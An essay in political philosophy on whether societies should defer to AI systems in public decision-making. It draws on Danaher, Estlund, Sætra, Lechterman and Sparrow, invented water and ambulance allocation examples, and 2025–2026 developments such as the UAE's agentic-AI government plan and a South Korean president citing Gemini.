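# Deferring to Algorithmic Governance: The Case For and Against

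## What it means to defer to algorithmic governance

Algorithmic governance is the use of computer systems to make, or largely determine, decisions that bind people, such as who receives a benefit, which tax returns are audited, and how farms and towns share a river. Governments have done some of this for decades, mostly with programs that applied fixed rules. Newer AI systems can plan and carry out long tasks with little help, which has turned a fairly technical subject into a political one. If such systems can run public institutions and divide scarce resources better than officials do, people may have good reason to hand these decisions over, but also to keep human institutions even if they perform somewhat worse.

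A related word, algocracy, refers to a whole system of rule. The sociologist A. Aneesh developed it in work on labour migration to describe a way of organising people in which algorithms structure and limit what they do, as prices do in a market and laws and regulations do in a bureaucracy. The philosopher John Danaher then brought the word into political theory. *The Threat of Algocracy* describes a system in which algorithms collect and organise the data behind decisions and help to process and pass on that data, which shapes how the people inside the system deal with one another and with the public. Danaher uses the word neutrally and does not mean that machines seize power. The categories also overlap. For example, a tax office that follows a statute and picks its audits by software is a bureaucracy and partly an algocracy.

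### Goals, rules and cases

"Letting an algorithm decide" can mean very different things. For example, a regional water authority might have one reservoir that serves towns, orchards and grain farms. In a dry summer they request 100 million cubic metres of water, but the reservoir can release only 80 million. Someone has to choose the objective, which is the quantity or goal the authority will try to maximise. Someone also has to choose an allocation rule, which turns the objective and the forecast into shares. Individual cases then have to be settled, such as whether a grower whose pump failed in June may draw extra water in July.

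The choice of objective and rule matters a great deal, as some invented figures show (in millions of cubic metres):

| | Towns | Orchards | Grain farms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requests | 20 | 30 | 50 |
| Same percentage cut for everyone | 16 | 24 | 40 |
| Towns in full, farms share the rest in proportion | 20 | 22.5 | 37.5 |
| Highest economic value first | 20 | 30 | 30 |

The last row assumes that water is worth most in the towns and least on grain. Grain farmers get 80, 75 or 60 per cent of what they asked for, depending on the row. A better rainfall forecast would help the authority under any of these rules, but the authority would still have to choose which one to adopt. So the claim that an algorithm "allocates better" is incomplete without a stated objective.

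In practice the levels overlap. An authority that tells a system only to maximise the value of the harvest has left the system to choose the rule. If engineers train the system to imitate twenty years of past allocations, it will reproduce the priorities of the officials who made them, including ones they never stated.

### Consulting, delegating and deferring

The water authority consults a system when it asks for a forecast or a draft schedule and then decides for itself. It delegates when it lets the system make a class of decisions, usually within limits and with a right to revoke that power. Deference means acting on the system's decision because the system made it, without requiring that one's own judgment agree. An outsider could identify consulting and delegating from an organisation chart, but deference is harder to see because it depends on why people act as they do.

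How much someone delegates to software can differ from how much they defer to it. A director who signs every weekly schedule without reading it has officially only consulted the software, but in practice she defers to it completely. An engineer who lets the software run the gates overnight, then checks the log each morning against her own calculations and reverses any decision she disagrees with, has delegated a lot but hardly defers at all. Deference is not foolish in itself, since people defer to surgeons and bridge engineers all the time, mostly with good reason.

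Another vocabulary describes how close a person stands to the decision. Danaher borrows it from the debate about military drones:

- With a human in the loop, the system acts only on a human command. The water software proposes a schedule, and no gate moves until an engineer approves it.
- With a human on the loop, the system acts on its own while a person watches and can override it. The software opens and closes the gates, and the engineer can stop it.
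- With a human out of the loop, the system acts without oversight or override.

Danaher uses tax enforcement as an example. An in-the-loop system picks targets for audit when an official asks it to. An on-the-loop system sorts through data continuously and issues recommendations, even court summonses, and officials decide whether to carry them out.

These labels are less informative than they seem. As Danaher points out, people may scrutinise an algorithm's recommendation or merely implement it, and some systems rely on factors too complex for anyone to put into words. An engineer who cannot tell why the software recommends cutting the orchards this week is poorly placed to overrule it, even if the rules put her in the loop. To find out whether an authority defers, one would want to know how often its staff reject the system's output and why.

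### Legitimacy and accountability

Legitimacy gives an institution the right to make binding decisions, as distinct from the power to enforce them. Danaher sorts accounts of legitimacy into three schools. Pure instrumentalists judge a procedure only by its results, so the better it serves aims such as less crime or more well-being, the more legitimate they consider it. Pure proceduralists think it is hard to know the ideal outcome in advance, so they look for virtues in the procedure itself, such as whether the people it affects can understand it and contribute. Mixed accounts consider both the results and the procedure.

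Danaher favours the mixed account, because either pure version leads to odd conclusions. If only results counted, cruelty to witnesses might be fine so long as it made verdicts more accurate. If only procedure counted, a process that plainly led to a bad decision might pass because it treated everyone with respect on the way there. (Danaher doubts that anyone is a pure instrumentalist, though some theorists of democracy come near it.)

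Suppose the water software raises the valley's income by a tenth, but the farmers lose their say in the allocation. On the results account, the authority now has a stronger right to bind them. On the procedural account, it has a weaker right, or none. On the mixed account, the answer depends on how much say the farmers lost and how much the valley gained, and nobody has a formula for weighing one against the other. Much of the disagreement over algorithmic governance starts with the choice among these accounts. Someone who holds the results account and believes the system does better has little left to object to. Danaher's worry that people cannot understand such systems well enough to take part in decisions is strongest if procedure matters in its own right.

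Accountability is narrower than legitimacy. It is a decision-maker's duty to explain its decisions to people who can correct, sanction or remove it. A board is not fully accountable to a grain farmer if it explains clearly why her share fell but she has nobody to appeal to, or if she can vote the board out but never learns how it reached its decision. Officials can lose their jobs or reputations, but it is less clear what would count as a sanction against software, even when a government gives it an official's title, as Albania did when it named an AI system a minister in 2025.

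### The plan in the United Arab Emirates

The United Arab Emirates has already announced something close to large-scale delegation. On 23 April 2026 its prime minister, Sheikh Mohammed bin Rashid Al Maktoum, set a two-year deadline for moving half of the government's sectors and services to agentic AI, meaning systems that carry out a series of actions without a person directing each step. He described the aim as "autonomous execution and decision-making" (Dubai Media Office, *Mohammed bin Rashid unveils framework to deploy agentic AI*), but in the same speech he called AI an "executive partner to support decisions", which sounds more like consultation. He added that the government would assess ministers and directors general partly on how fast they adopted the new standards, which doesn't measure whether their decisions improve.

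The Cabinet approved the first phase on 18 May. Dubai Media Office's *UAE Cabinet, chaired by Mohammed bin Rashid, approves federal framework* says the phase covers services for citizens, residents, businesses and the general public, and includes training for 80,000 federal employees. Each ministry sets up a team under its own head, and the team chooses its own targets and indicators. The first four agents, introduced two days later, were modest. Dubai Protocol's *Mohammed bin Rashid attends national retreat showcasing projects* (2026) describes one that supports procurement staff, one that helps to verify data in tax audits, one that finds information for customer service workers, and one that manages IT services and assists technicians. None of the four sets a goal or writes an allocation rule. In terms of the water authority example, they work on individual cases, mostly by assisting employees.

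On 25 November the Cabinet expanded the plan, approving a full strategy and a shared platform, FedAI, on which federal bodies will build and run their agents. It also approved the rollout from March 2027 of Mira, an assistant for everyone who uses government services. The targets in Gulf News' *UAE Cabinet, chaired by Mohammed bin Rashid, approves the UAE Government Concierge* (2026) include halving the time government operations take and improving the quality and accuracy of government outputs by 90 per cent. The 90 per cent figure means little without an explanation of how to measure quality.

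A law issued in December, by contrast, limits how far federal bodies in the UAE can defer to AI. Al Amir (2026), in *UAE issues landmark law regulating AI use in federal entities*, reports that these bodies may now use AI to carry out their functions and make decisions, without amendments to each statute. But using AI does not count as transferring or delegating a body's powers. AI systems may only analyse and recommend, and may not exercise discretion, the choice that a statute leaves to an official's judgment. Federal bodies must tell people when AI played a substantive part in preparing a decision with legal consequences for them, and those people keep their rights to object, challenge the decision and ask for a review.

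Such a law would let the water authority use software to apply a fixed rule, such as a one-quarter cut for every farm, but would reserve the hardship exemption for a person. This is a much tighter limit than the April announcement suggested. The law requires oversight in proportion to a system's risk and autonomy, but that could mean close review or an occasional glance. It also governs who holds the power, while deference depends on what officials do with a recommendation when their superiors grade them on speed. Outside experts had raised a similar point in June in Computer Weekly's *UAE’s push towards agentic AI raises stakes for governance and accountability* (2026), calling for working controls as well as policy documents.

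### A president asks a chatbot

The Emirati Cabinet also consults AI, which seems much less drastic. In September it adopted 32 specialised AI advisers that analyse policies and legislation and make recommendations to ministers, according to Dubai Eye's *UAE Cabinet adopts AI Advisor System to support decision-making*. A dispute in South Korea the following month showed that even asking an AI a question can be contentious.

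South Korean President Lee Jae Myung broke with custom by bringing the head of a new investigative agency into a Cabinet meeting. The opposition objected that sitting in Cabinet would compromise the agency's independence, since it might one day have to investigate the president or the government. On 21 October Lee replied on X with a post headed "I asked Gemini", which included answers from Google's chatbot. According to Gemini, keeping such chiefs out contradicted the Government Organization Act, which places their agencies under the president. *Why Gemini is at the center of Korean politics* (Yi, 2026) recounts what followed. Opposition politicians put their own questions to Gemini and published answers that suited them, including that regular attendance was inappropriate. One lawmaker accused Lee of getting "a biased answer through a biased question". Another asked why the country should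 not simply replace the president with Gemini. Lee's office replied that he had only checked facts about the law and had not asked an AI how to govern.

On those facts, Lee consulted the chatbot but did not defer to it. He had been calling for the chiefs to attend since January, months before the post, and he said he had already known the answer. The contradictory replies are also less damning than they look, since the politicians asked different questions. A chatbot's answer to the legal question of whether a statute puts an agency under the president does not settle whether the agency's chief should sit in Cabinet, given what the public may think. That second question is about what to value. But Lee did display the output in public as a reason for others to agree, which comes close to asking the public to defer.

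A Korean journalist asked the AI researcher Joanna Bryson how a leader's use of AI could stay under control. Bryson (2026), in *Can a president consult an AI oracle?*, argues that the more powerful someone is, the more it matters that a network of others holds that power to account, and that leaders should say where their knowledge comes from so that others can check it. Checking a chatbot's answer takes extra work, because the sources it lists may not be the ones that produced the answer. For hard questions, Bryson tries several independent models, preferably from different countries. Lee was at least open about how he uses AI. Han (2026), in *Lee showed how he uses AI. Trump isn't telling*, reports that Donald Trump said he uses AI but declined to say how.

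Quiet consultation of this kind is already common. Schneier and Sanders (2025), in *Are We Ready to Be Governed by Artificial Intelligence?*, cite a Colombian judge who used AI to help with a ruling in 2023, and a US circuit judge, Kevin Newsom, who has used it for second opinions on the plain meaning of words in statutes. Judges may have no duty to disclose this. Schneier and Sanders think AI already helps govern people, though they do not expect it to govern them fully soon.

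### Three positions and two charges

People who accept all these distinctions still disagree about what to do:

- Defer to the better decision-maker: where a system reliably produces better results than people do, people should act on its decisions.
- Keep rule in human hands: people should make the decisions that bind them, even when that costs something in results.
- Delegate to several systems within limits: people should hand over bounded tasks to a number of independent systems and institutions that can check one another, and keep the power to take the tasks back.

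Schneier and Sanders are close to the third. Their first principle is that AI in a democracy should spread power rather than concentrate it, so they are open to individual judges choosing their own tools but worry about a whole judiciary using one company's product.

Each side also has an unflattering explanation of the other. Those who would defer accuse defenders of human institutions of nostalgia, or what psychologists call status quo bias. They say the defenders prefer the old water board only because it already exists, and would never invent it today. "Adaptation" is used both as advice and as a criticism. Omar Al Olama, the Emirati minister of state for AI, told officials in May that governments that fall behind risk a widening capability gap, Dubai Protocol reports. His argument is about competition between states, and leaves open whether people in the faster state are better governed.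 Critics use the word to suggest that people who come to welcome algorithmic rule may only have adjusted their wishes to what is on offer, as farmers might stop wanting a say in the water allocation a few years after losing it.

Both charges are about how someone came to hold a view, which can be correct even if they came to it for poor reasons. A farmer may be attached to the water board purely out of habit and still be right that it is the only body in the valley she can vote out.

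## The case for deferring to the better decision-maker

Most people think the best surgeon should operate and the best engineer should inspect the bridge. The case for deferring to AI systems extends that idea to government. Political philosophers use the word epistocracy for rule by whoever is most likely to make correct decisions. Plato wanted philosophers to rule, and John Stuart Mill proposed a milder version in which everybody could vote but educated people got extra votes. The philosopher David Estlund, a modern opponent of epistocracy, stated the argument for it clearly in *Making truth safe for democracy* in order to find where it fails.

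### The argument in four steps

Danaher restates Estlund's argument. In plain terms, it runs as follows:

1. Some outcomes are better than others whatever procedure leads to them, and people should judge a procedure's legitimacy by those outcomes.
2. Some decision-makers know better than others what those outcomes are and how to reach them.
3. Giving those decision-makers most or all of the authority makes good outcomes likelier.
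4. So authority should go to them.

It is easy to accept the first step's claim that some outcomes are better than others, however a government brings them about. A famine, for example, is worse than a good harvest. The step also makes outcomes the test of legitimacy, which is more contentious.

Estlund finds the second step hard to deny, though it sounds insulting. He argues that we can believe in human equality without thinking everyone is equally wise about politics, because equality means giving everyone equal moral regard and perhaps thinking everyone capable of virtue.

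Aristotle objected to the third step because even the wisest citizen would usually decide better with others. Estlund's *Why Not Epistocracy* compares this to an exam, in which the top scorer working alone would do worse than the top few working together. But Aristotle allowed an exception for someone so far ahead that consulting others would gain nothing and lose a lot. He thought it would be ridiculous for others to claim authority over such a person. It is hard to think of a human ruler who fits that description, but an AI system might, at least for some decisions. It could also listen to everyone first. As Estlund points out, the value of a wide discussion doesn't depend on giving all the participants a vote.

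### An AI system in the expert's place

Epistocracy does not require a permanent ruling class. A group might know best about only a few decisions, and only for a while, a point Danaher takes from the philosopher Kasper Lippert-Rasmussen. A system that shared out the reservoir better than the water board would satisfy the second step for the reservoir, even if it was worse at everything else. Donahue (2025), in *AI rule and a fundamental objection to epistocracy*, argues that the most popular objections to epistocracy do not apply when the ruler is an AI. Several of the standard objections are at least weaker in that case.

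One objection to deferring to experts is that people can't agree on who they are. Voters have little to go on when two equally qualified economists disagree. Software is easier to test than human experts. A water authority could run the past thirty summers through three systems, ask its own engineers to plan the same summers, and compare the shortages. But this comparison identifies the best decision-maker only if everyone agrees on what counts as a good summer.

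Class interest can also bias human decision-makers. Estlund's demographic objection to Mill is that educated people come disproportionately from certain races and classes, and their biases could cancel out whatever their education adds. Software belongs to no class. It can reproduce its programmers' biases, as Danaher says, though programmers who watch for this may be able to reduce it. Danaher also reports, without endorsing it, the legal scholar Tal Zarsky's suggestion that privileged people may prefer human officials to do the profiling in policing because they can count on those officials to be biased in their favour. If so, some of the support for human discretion comes from class interest.

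Lechterman writes in *The Perfect Politician* that automated politicians are attractive partly because they do not get tired and are hard to bribe. A contractor can't bribe the software, but he can still bribe the official who buys it or the engineer who sets its objective, and that single bribe could tilt every decision the system makes.

Another objection is that people may be unable to understand the decisions that bind them, which Danaher thinks is even more likely with algorithms than with human experts. He thinks taxpayers must be able to examine the factors a system uses to pick out probable evaders, not just be told that it does so. *The root of algocratic illegitimacy* (2025) disagrees. It argues that opacity undermines legitimacy only when it leads to violations of people's rights or of duties owed to them, and that algorithms do not seem to be subject to such duties in the way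 human rulers are. But even if algorithms have no such duties, the ministry that installed the software still owes an explanation to a farmer who wrongly lost her water.

An algorithmic ruler would also be harder to remove. Voters can dismiss an expert they no longer believe, but *AI-Enhanced Deliberative Democracy and the Future of the Collective Will* (2025) asks who would be qualified to resist a judgment that people deem superintelligent, and warns that deference would then become blind.

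### Sætra's shallow defence

In *A shallow defence of a technocracy of artificial intelligence*, Sætra (2020) builds a related argument from three premises. The first purpose of politics is to work out a society's fundamental values, which then serve as the test of its policies. Governments should enact the policies that do best on that test. And AI is better than people at finding and enacting such policies in certain areas, including engineering and complex economic questions. Sætra calls the result a technocracy, meaning rule by technical experts. Because people keep control of the goals, his proposal is more limited than that of the four-step argument.

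To set technical doubts aside, Sætra imagines a "magical decision box" of unknown origin. A society feeds it goals and constraints, and it produces policies. In rigorous tests it significantly outperforms human experts, and it has made no major errors so far, but nobody can work out how it works. He then considers five political harms that might count against using it.

One objection is that people may need politics to live well, as Aristotle is often taken to have thought. Sætra replies that most citizens take little part in politics now, so they would lose little if AI replaced the bureaucrats. His reply works as a comparison with the present, but it won't persuade anyone who thinks people already have too little say.

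A government in which people take no part might also lack legitimacy. Sætra answers that under an AI technocracy everyone would be equally free to debate values, though equally excluded from working out policy, and that politics might be easier to join if it were only about values. He points to WeBuildAI, a project that involved people in designing an algorithm for delivering donated food. The service became more efficient, and people thought the results were fairer. This is encouraging, but a food charity has to settle far fewer disagreements than a parliament does.

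Some people object that machines lack morality and so should not make decisions that affect human welfare. Sætra thinks this would rule out far too much, including self-driving cars and the algorithms that some courts use in bail decisions. Some critics do want courts to stop using those algorithms. Sætra adds that machines that can't be moral can't become morally corrupt either.

On transparency, Sætra would judge an AI by its results, much as politicians judge a tax reform without following all the economics behind it. Danaher rejects this kind of reply because the opacity of present governments is no reason to accept a more serious form of it. Sætra responds that he claims only that AI would improve on what exists. He also argues that AI counts as transparent if nobody hides its methods or inputs. That is a very loose use of the word, since a grain farmer could receive all the code and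 every number in a neural network and still have no idea why her share fell.

The last harm is to accountability. Sætra suggests holding the system's producers legally responsible or setting up a human council to control the system. He concedes that few people could exercise such control, and his whole scheme requires both a better-educated public and the council, which does not yet exist.

His other conditions include backup systems, monitoring for bias, and political control over society's direction. The defence is "shallow" partly because it leaves out bias, privacy and liberty, and it assumes that AI makes better policy without trying to prove it. Sætra writes that if God had made the box, people should use it, but actual systems come from companies, most of which want to make a profit. In a later interview, Pondering AI's *The Problem of Democracy with Henrik Skaug Sætra*, he said that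 "we should be wary of trying to go all out" on technocracy.

### Could democracy become obsolete?

Many people are open to the idea in principle. In a 2021 survey by IE University that Lechterman cites, 51 per cent of Europeans supported replacing at least some politicians with AI. Support was 40 per cent in the United States, 31 per cent in Britain and above 75 per cent in China. Most people had not yet used a modern chatbot, so the answers reflect frustration with politicians more than opinions about any particular technology.

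Lechterman asks what would follow if AI did secure better outcomes. He imagines an "algocrat" that has read everything in digital form, knows what citizens want, and rules by its own judgment of justice and the common good. Unlike Sætra's technocrat, the algocrat also sets the goals.

Many philosophers defend democracy instrumentally, because democracies tend to respect rights, settle conflicts peacefully and become prosperous. Lechterman draws an inference from this that is hard to fault. If an algorithmic ruler, or algocrat, did these things more reliably, and engineers had dealt with problems such as bias and hacking, then a consistent instrumentalist would have to regard handing over power to it as a moral obligation.

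Other philosophers value democracy as part of social equality, since giving some people more power than others marks them as superior. Lechterman doubts that this argument helps the case against algocracy much either. The algocrat would not live among people or collect privileges, so being ruled by it need not place any citizen above another. This reply is less convincing, because some people would own the computers and be able to alter the model, and their fellow citizens would have good reason to see them as a ruling class.

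Lechterman thinks the arguments for democracy may need stronger foundations, but he doesn't conclude that democracy is obsolete. According to the University of Oslo, Sætra similarly concludes that if human involvement in politics matters, it may need new and stronger defences.

### Who pays for human rule

A more concrete argument is that if human institutions make worse decisions than algorithms would, those decisions will harm people, and the people harmed may not be the ones who most want to keep those institutions.

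Suppose a region of five million people has to decide where to station its ambulances. Under the rule a committee prefers, 1,100 people a year would die before help arrives, compared with 1,000 under an AI system's rule. Keeping the committee's rule would therefore mean 100 more deaths a year. Spread evenly, that is an extra risk of 1 in 50,000 a year for each resident, or a loss of $200 each if each death is valued at $10 million. Plenty of people might think keeping humans in charge is worth that.

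But the risk may be far from even. Suppose 80 of the extra deaths occur in remote districts:

| | Residents | Extra deaths a year | Extra risk per resident | Cost per resident |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Remote districts | 500,000 | 80 | 1 in 6,250 | $1,600 |
| Rest of the region | 4,500,000 | 20 | 1 in 225,000 | $44 |

The majority outnumbers the remote districts nine to one, and can vote to keep the committee at a cost of $44 each. Residents of the remote districts run 36 times the risk. Someone may reasonably accept danger for a principle, but imposing that danger on a stranger who doesn't share the principle is much harder to justify. People who would defer to the system think its critics tend to forget these strangers, whose deaths look like bad luck rather than the result of a political preference.

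This argument supports using the better rule more strongly than it supports deference. The committee could study the system's rule, adopt it, and save all 100 lives while keeping its authority. Deference saves more only if the committee would reject good advice, or if its overrides would make outcomes worse more often than better. Experiments on allocation can help determine how often that happens.

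The yearly average could also mislead. If the system saved 100 lives in each of nineteen years and then failed in the twentieth, causing 1,900 deaths, it would have saved nobody on balance. A long run of good years would not rule out such a failure.

### Getting used to new rulers

Rule by software strikes many people as alien, but defenders of deference reply that courts, civil services and central banks once did too. The *Federalist Papers* argued for giving senior judges unlimited terms, on the ground that few people combined the necessary knowledge with integrity. In the United States, political patronage decided who got most federal jobs until the Pendleton Act of 1883 began to replace it with competitive examinations. In Britain, the finance minister had the final say on interest rates until 1997, when the government gave that power to the Bank of England. In each case, specialists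 whom voters could not directly remove gained authority, and most people came to find the arrangement normal.

Sætra similarly argues that large, complex societies already rely on bureaucracies, expert rule and elected representatives, so moving to an AI technocracy may be less radical than it looks.

These precedents show that strangeness is poor evidence against an institution. A reversal test, which asks whether people would also resist a change in the opposite direction, can help show whether they are merely attached to what they have. But the examples are all institutions that lasted. People have also got used to censors and hereditary lords, so getting used to algorithmic rule wouldn't show that they were right to accept it.

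The precedents also involve handing over only limited power. Higher courts can overturn a judge's ruling. The British government still sets the inflation target that the Bank of England must meet, and Parliament could take back the power over interest rates. These precedents support deferring to Sætra's technocrat, which pursues goals that people set, much more than deferring to Lechterman's algocrat.

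### What rapid AI progress adds

Sætra's examples of AI's abilities in 2020 included chess, Go and the AI Economist, a system that designed tax policies inside a simulation. The evidence for the second step is now much stronger for well-specified problems. During 2026, AI systems solved mathematical problems that people had failed to solve for decades, and produced proofs that a computer can check, so people can verify the results without trusting the system. The results of some government work are also easy to check. For example, a forecast of how much water will reach the reservoir in July can be compared with the actual amount in August.

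Much of politics is different, and Estlund uses car mechanics to explain why. If one mechanic gets a car running smoothly and another fails, the owner knows which is better, because nobody disputes that cars should run smoothly. People do dispute whether the state should raise or lower taxes, and whether it should punish criminals more or less harshly. They need an expert who knows which of these things to do, but they can't use a record of success to identify that person when they disagree about what success is.

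The ambulance example has the same difficulty as the reservoir. Suppose one rule would save 100 people with an average of 8 years left to live, and another would save 60 people with an average of 50 years left. The first saves more lives, but the second saves more years of life, 3,000 against 800. More accurate estimates wouldn't settle which rule to choose.

A defender of deference could reply that an AI might be better at ethics too. That is possible, but it would be hard to verify. A computer can check an AI's mathematical proof, but there is no comparable check on an answer about justice. Citizens would have to judge the answer by their own moral views, which are what they disagree about. Sætra's proposal to leave the goals to people avoids much of this problem, though he accepts that technical choices are political too.

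### Which step each opponent denies

Opponents of epistocracy reject the argument at different points. Lippert-Rasmussen's *Estlund on Epistocracy* describes democrats who deny the first step because they think political questions are matters of personal preference, with nothing for an expert to know. Danaher, who holds a mixed account of legitimacy, accepts outcomes as one test but not as the only one.

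Other democrats deny the second step because they think political knowledge is evenly spread. Socrates denied it because he thought nobody had such knowledge. Followers of the economist Friedrich Hayek argue that the knowledge an allocator needs is scattered among too many people for any central body to collect.

Estlund rejects the move to the fourth step. In *Epistemic Proceduralism and Democratic Authority*, he grants that some people know better what to do, but asks "what makes you boss?" The philosopher Thomas Mulligan replies that Estlund's objections would defeat democracy too.

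Donahue also rejects that move, even for an AI that makes correct decisions more often than any person or group could. He argues that a people under its rule would have too little opportunity to build a record of moral achievement together.

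## The case for human rule even when algorithms decide better

Suppose an AI system decides better than people do, by a standard that the people under it accept. The valley wastes less water, and the ambulance system saves its 100 lives a year. Anyone who still wants people to rule then needs a reason that doesn't depend on results. Philosophers have offered several, and some count against existing governments almost as much as against software.

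### Being right and being in charge

Estlund calls the step from expertise to authority the expert/boss fallacy, and asks the expert, "what makes you boss?" A patient should usually believe a good doctor, but the doctor's right to operate comes mainly from the patient's consent. Most people never consented to their government, so its authority needs some other basis, and expertise is a tempting one. But suppose one religion is true and its followers therefore know best how everyone should live. Anyone who thinks knowledge alone gives a right to rule must accept rule by those believers, even while sincerely doubting that the believers know anything special.

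Estlund requires a justification for authority to be acceptable to all "qualified" points of view. He doesn't require everyone to accept it, since a Nazi could then veto any decent government. A view can be false and still qualify, so atheists can reject a justification that depends on Catholic doctrine even if that doctrine is true.

He thinks democracy passes the test roughly as juries do. A jailer has to respect the verdict of a properly run trial even when the jury got it wrong, partly because trials tend to get things right. Democratic laws bind people for a similar reason, so democracy has to be more accurate than a coin toss and the most accurate of the procedures that all qualified views can accept, but it doesn't have to be the most accurate procedure available.

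If a more accurate AI system became acceptable to all qualified views, it would be preferable to democracy by Estlund's own standard. He has said that "what makes you boss?" is not a rhetorical question and may have a satisfactory answer in some cases. In Cato Unbound's *The Circularity of General Acceptability?* (2006), which quotes him on this, the economist Bryan Caplan replies that "because I know best" sounds like a better answer than "because there are more of us".

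A proven record could plausibly meet the test for some tasks. Suppose software has run the valley's flood gates for thirty years and has prevented floods that engineers would have missed. Everyone wants to avoid floods, and anyone can check the record, so it is hard to see how anyone could reasonably object. Estlund also holds that if refusing consent to an authority would be morally wrong, the authority binds people as if they had consented. He has juries in mind, but refusing consent to the flood software might be wrong for the same reason. *Normative Consent and Epistemic Conceptions of Democratic Authority* argues that this kind of consent, if it binds people at all, would bind them to whichever procedure finds the best answers, democratic or not.

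As with Estlund's car mechanics, though, a record can't settle what counts as success. Nobody can prove which values are the correct ones to build into AI systems, and supporters of democratic approaches hope to fill that gap by giving everyone affected a say (Steingrüber and Baum, 2025, *Justifications for Democratizing AI Alignment and Their Prospects*). Peter, in *Political Authority and Expertise*, doubts that robust enough expertise exists on many complex political issues.

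*Authority and Expertise* argues for a limit on expert rule without using Estlund's test. It holds that the only plausible case for an expert's authority is that obeying makes up for people's own unreliability, and that this case fails if obeying leads to very similar problems. Voters who are too careless to divide water well would still have to choose a system to obey and notice if someone tampered with it. This is a real difficulty but not always a fatal one, because judging a record can be easier than doing the work, as when patients choose surgeons without being able to operate.

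Mulligan objects that Estlund's test would also defeat democracy and every other plausible form of government. Plenty of sensible people doubt that majorities decide well. Estlund would have to explain why their doubt doesn't defeat democracy when similar doubts defeat rule by experts, and Mulligan thinks this requires a better definition of a reasonable objection.

### Decisions that people cannot follow

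Danaher argues that legitimate procedures must let people take part in decisions and understand them. Growing reliance on algorithms reduces both, so it threatens legitimacy even when the outcomes are good.

Danaher illustrates this with Amazon's warehouses. People used to store similar goods together, so a worker could find a book among the other books. Amazon's "chaotic storage" software assigns each item to any free space and then directs workers to it. This is apparently much more efficient, and everyone understands the purpose, but nobody could find anything without the software. He fears that public institutions will likewise move from systems that are fairly easy to follow to systems that nobody can follow.

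Building systems that people can understand is hard. Companies protect their code as a trade secret, and agencies hide theirs so that people can't game it. Machine-learning systems derive their rules from data, and their programmers often can't explain those rules. Even a simple algorithm usually runs on top of many others, and the output depends on how they all interact.

Danaher doesn't recommend removing the systems, because they are already widespread and often hard to notice, and society would lose real benefits, such as catching tax evaders and managing renewable electricity. He therefore looks for ways to keep these benefits while preserving human understanding, and finds problems with all of them.

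One option is human review. The European Union's 1995 data protection directive gave people a right, with exceptions, not to be subject to significant decisions made by software alone. But the reviewer may not understand the software either. If only specialists can, citizens and judges will have to trust them, which brings back rule by experts. Another option is to improve people's minds with drugs or implants, but modest improvements wouldn't be enough and radical ones are speculative. Some activists suggest that citizens record officials in return, but this would give citizens more data without helping them interpret it.

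The most practical option is to give everyone an AI assistant that explains the other systems. This was a proposal when Danaher wrote, and now anyone can ask a chatbot to explain a benefits decision. His worry still applies, because citizens have to trust one system's explanation of another. He cites chess teams that paired a person with a computer, in which strong players could be worse partners because they second-guessed the machine too often, so success seemed to require more deference.

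*The root of algocratic illegitimacy* replies to Danaher that opacity matters only through the further wrongs it leads to. Two invented cases help test this claim. In the first, a water authority's software mistakes a farmer's orchard for an empty field and cuts off her water, and she can't find out why. She has an obvious complaint, because the opacity hides the error and prevents her from appealing. In the second, the authority correctly applies a public rule when it cuts off a farmer's water, and an independent auditor confirms this, but nobody can explain the rainfall forecast behind the decision. It is much less clear that anyone has wronged this farmer, since she probably couldn't have followed a human hydrologist's forecast either.

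So the reply seems right about forecasts. It is weaker when the rule itself is opaque, because then neither the farmer nor the auditor can tell whether the farmer has been wronged.

A Dutch case fits the reply quite well. *The contractual vacuum* recounts how the District Court of The Hague held that an algorithmic system for detecting welfare fraud violated the right to private life, because the intrusion was not transparent or foreseeable enough. Opacity mattered because it was connected with a right. But the court applied that right to a system the state had set up, so it made no difference that the software itself had no duties.

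In *Regulating for AI Legitimacy*, Abiri (2026) defends a view closer to Danaher's. He argues that power is legitimate only if the people under it can recognise it as rightful, and that they can't do so without reasons they understand, however accurate the system is. Abiri does allow "credible substitutes" for reasons, which is a large concession, since a long public record and independent audits might count. Relying on what people come to believe is also dangerous, because subjects have sincerely believed in the divine right of kings.

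Some explanations also have little political use. An explanation might show a farmer that she would have got her full share if she had planted a fifth less. She would then know how to get her full share, but not whether the rule is fair to grain farms. Pamuk argues in *Beyond Transparency* that such "counterfactual" explanations, and transparency about how a system works, both leave people dependent in troubling ways. She prefers explanations that help the public scrutinise power.

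### A kind master

In 1970 the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky said that if people were lucky, computers might keep them as pets. Sparrow (2023) argues in *Friendly AI will still be our master* that this would be a disaster even if the computers were kind. His argument is about superintelligent AI, which would far exceed people at almost everything, and relies on Philip Pettit's theory of freedom.

For Pettit, people are dominated when someone else has the power to interfere arbitrarily in their lives, even if that power is used kindly. Interference is arbitrary if nothing forces the powerful party to respect the interests and opinions of the people affected. A law can restrict people without dominating them if they can effectively contest it. Sparrow says power must be "hostage to reason", meaning that rulers must justify what they do and citizens must be able to stop them if the justification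 fails, if necessary by overthrowing them.

Whether AI rule meets this condition depends a lot on whether citizens can switch the system off. If the valley's voters elect a board that can shut down the water software at any time, and farmers can challenge its decisions in court, the software seems to dominate them no more than the old water board did. *AI-Enhanced Deliberative Democracy and the Future of the Collective Will* similarly makes legitimacy depend on conditional authorisation, and authorisation is conditional only if citizens can withdraw it.

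But having a switch may not be enough. After fifteen years the engineers who knew how to run the gates by hand will have retired, and shutting down the software in August might kill the crops, so the farmers would put up with a lot before using the switch. If only a minister can use the switch, the farmers also depend on the minister's goodwill. If a majority controls it, the grain farmers could lose every vote and would still need the courts.

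Sparrow thinks people are unfree under a system nobody can switch off, even if it never harms them. Building an AI that would never want to act against people would not solve this, he argues, because it could still do so if it wanted to, and that is enough for domination. People would be free only if the AI were unable to act against their interests. He doubts that anyone could impose such a limit on a superintelligence, and locking in its motives would also lock in any mistakes.

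This may be too strict. A dam could drown everyone downstream, but nobody calls it their master, because it has no will. An AI that was incapable of wanting anything else might be more like the dam than a king, and Sparrow isn't sure it would count as an agent. But in that case the complaint would apply to the people who chose its motives. They might have died decades ago, leaving citizens under instructions that nobody alive could change.

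The deeper disagreement is about freedom. On the more common view, people are free if nobody actually stops them from doing what they want, so a kind AI ruler could leave them freer than they are today. A reader commenting on Forethought's newsletter makes this point, noting that most people already have little political power and could plausibly have more control over their lives under a benevolent emperor. Sparrow would reply that they would still have to please the emperor, just as many employees have to please a moody boss even if the boss has never fired anyone.

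### A people's own moral record

Donahue objects that AI rule denies a people, as a group, an adequate opportunity to build a moral record. Under an AI ruler, a nurse could still be brave and a neighbour generous. But a country might no longer be able to take credit for something like abolishing slavery or accepting refugees, because it wouldn't have made the decision.

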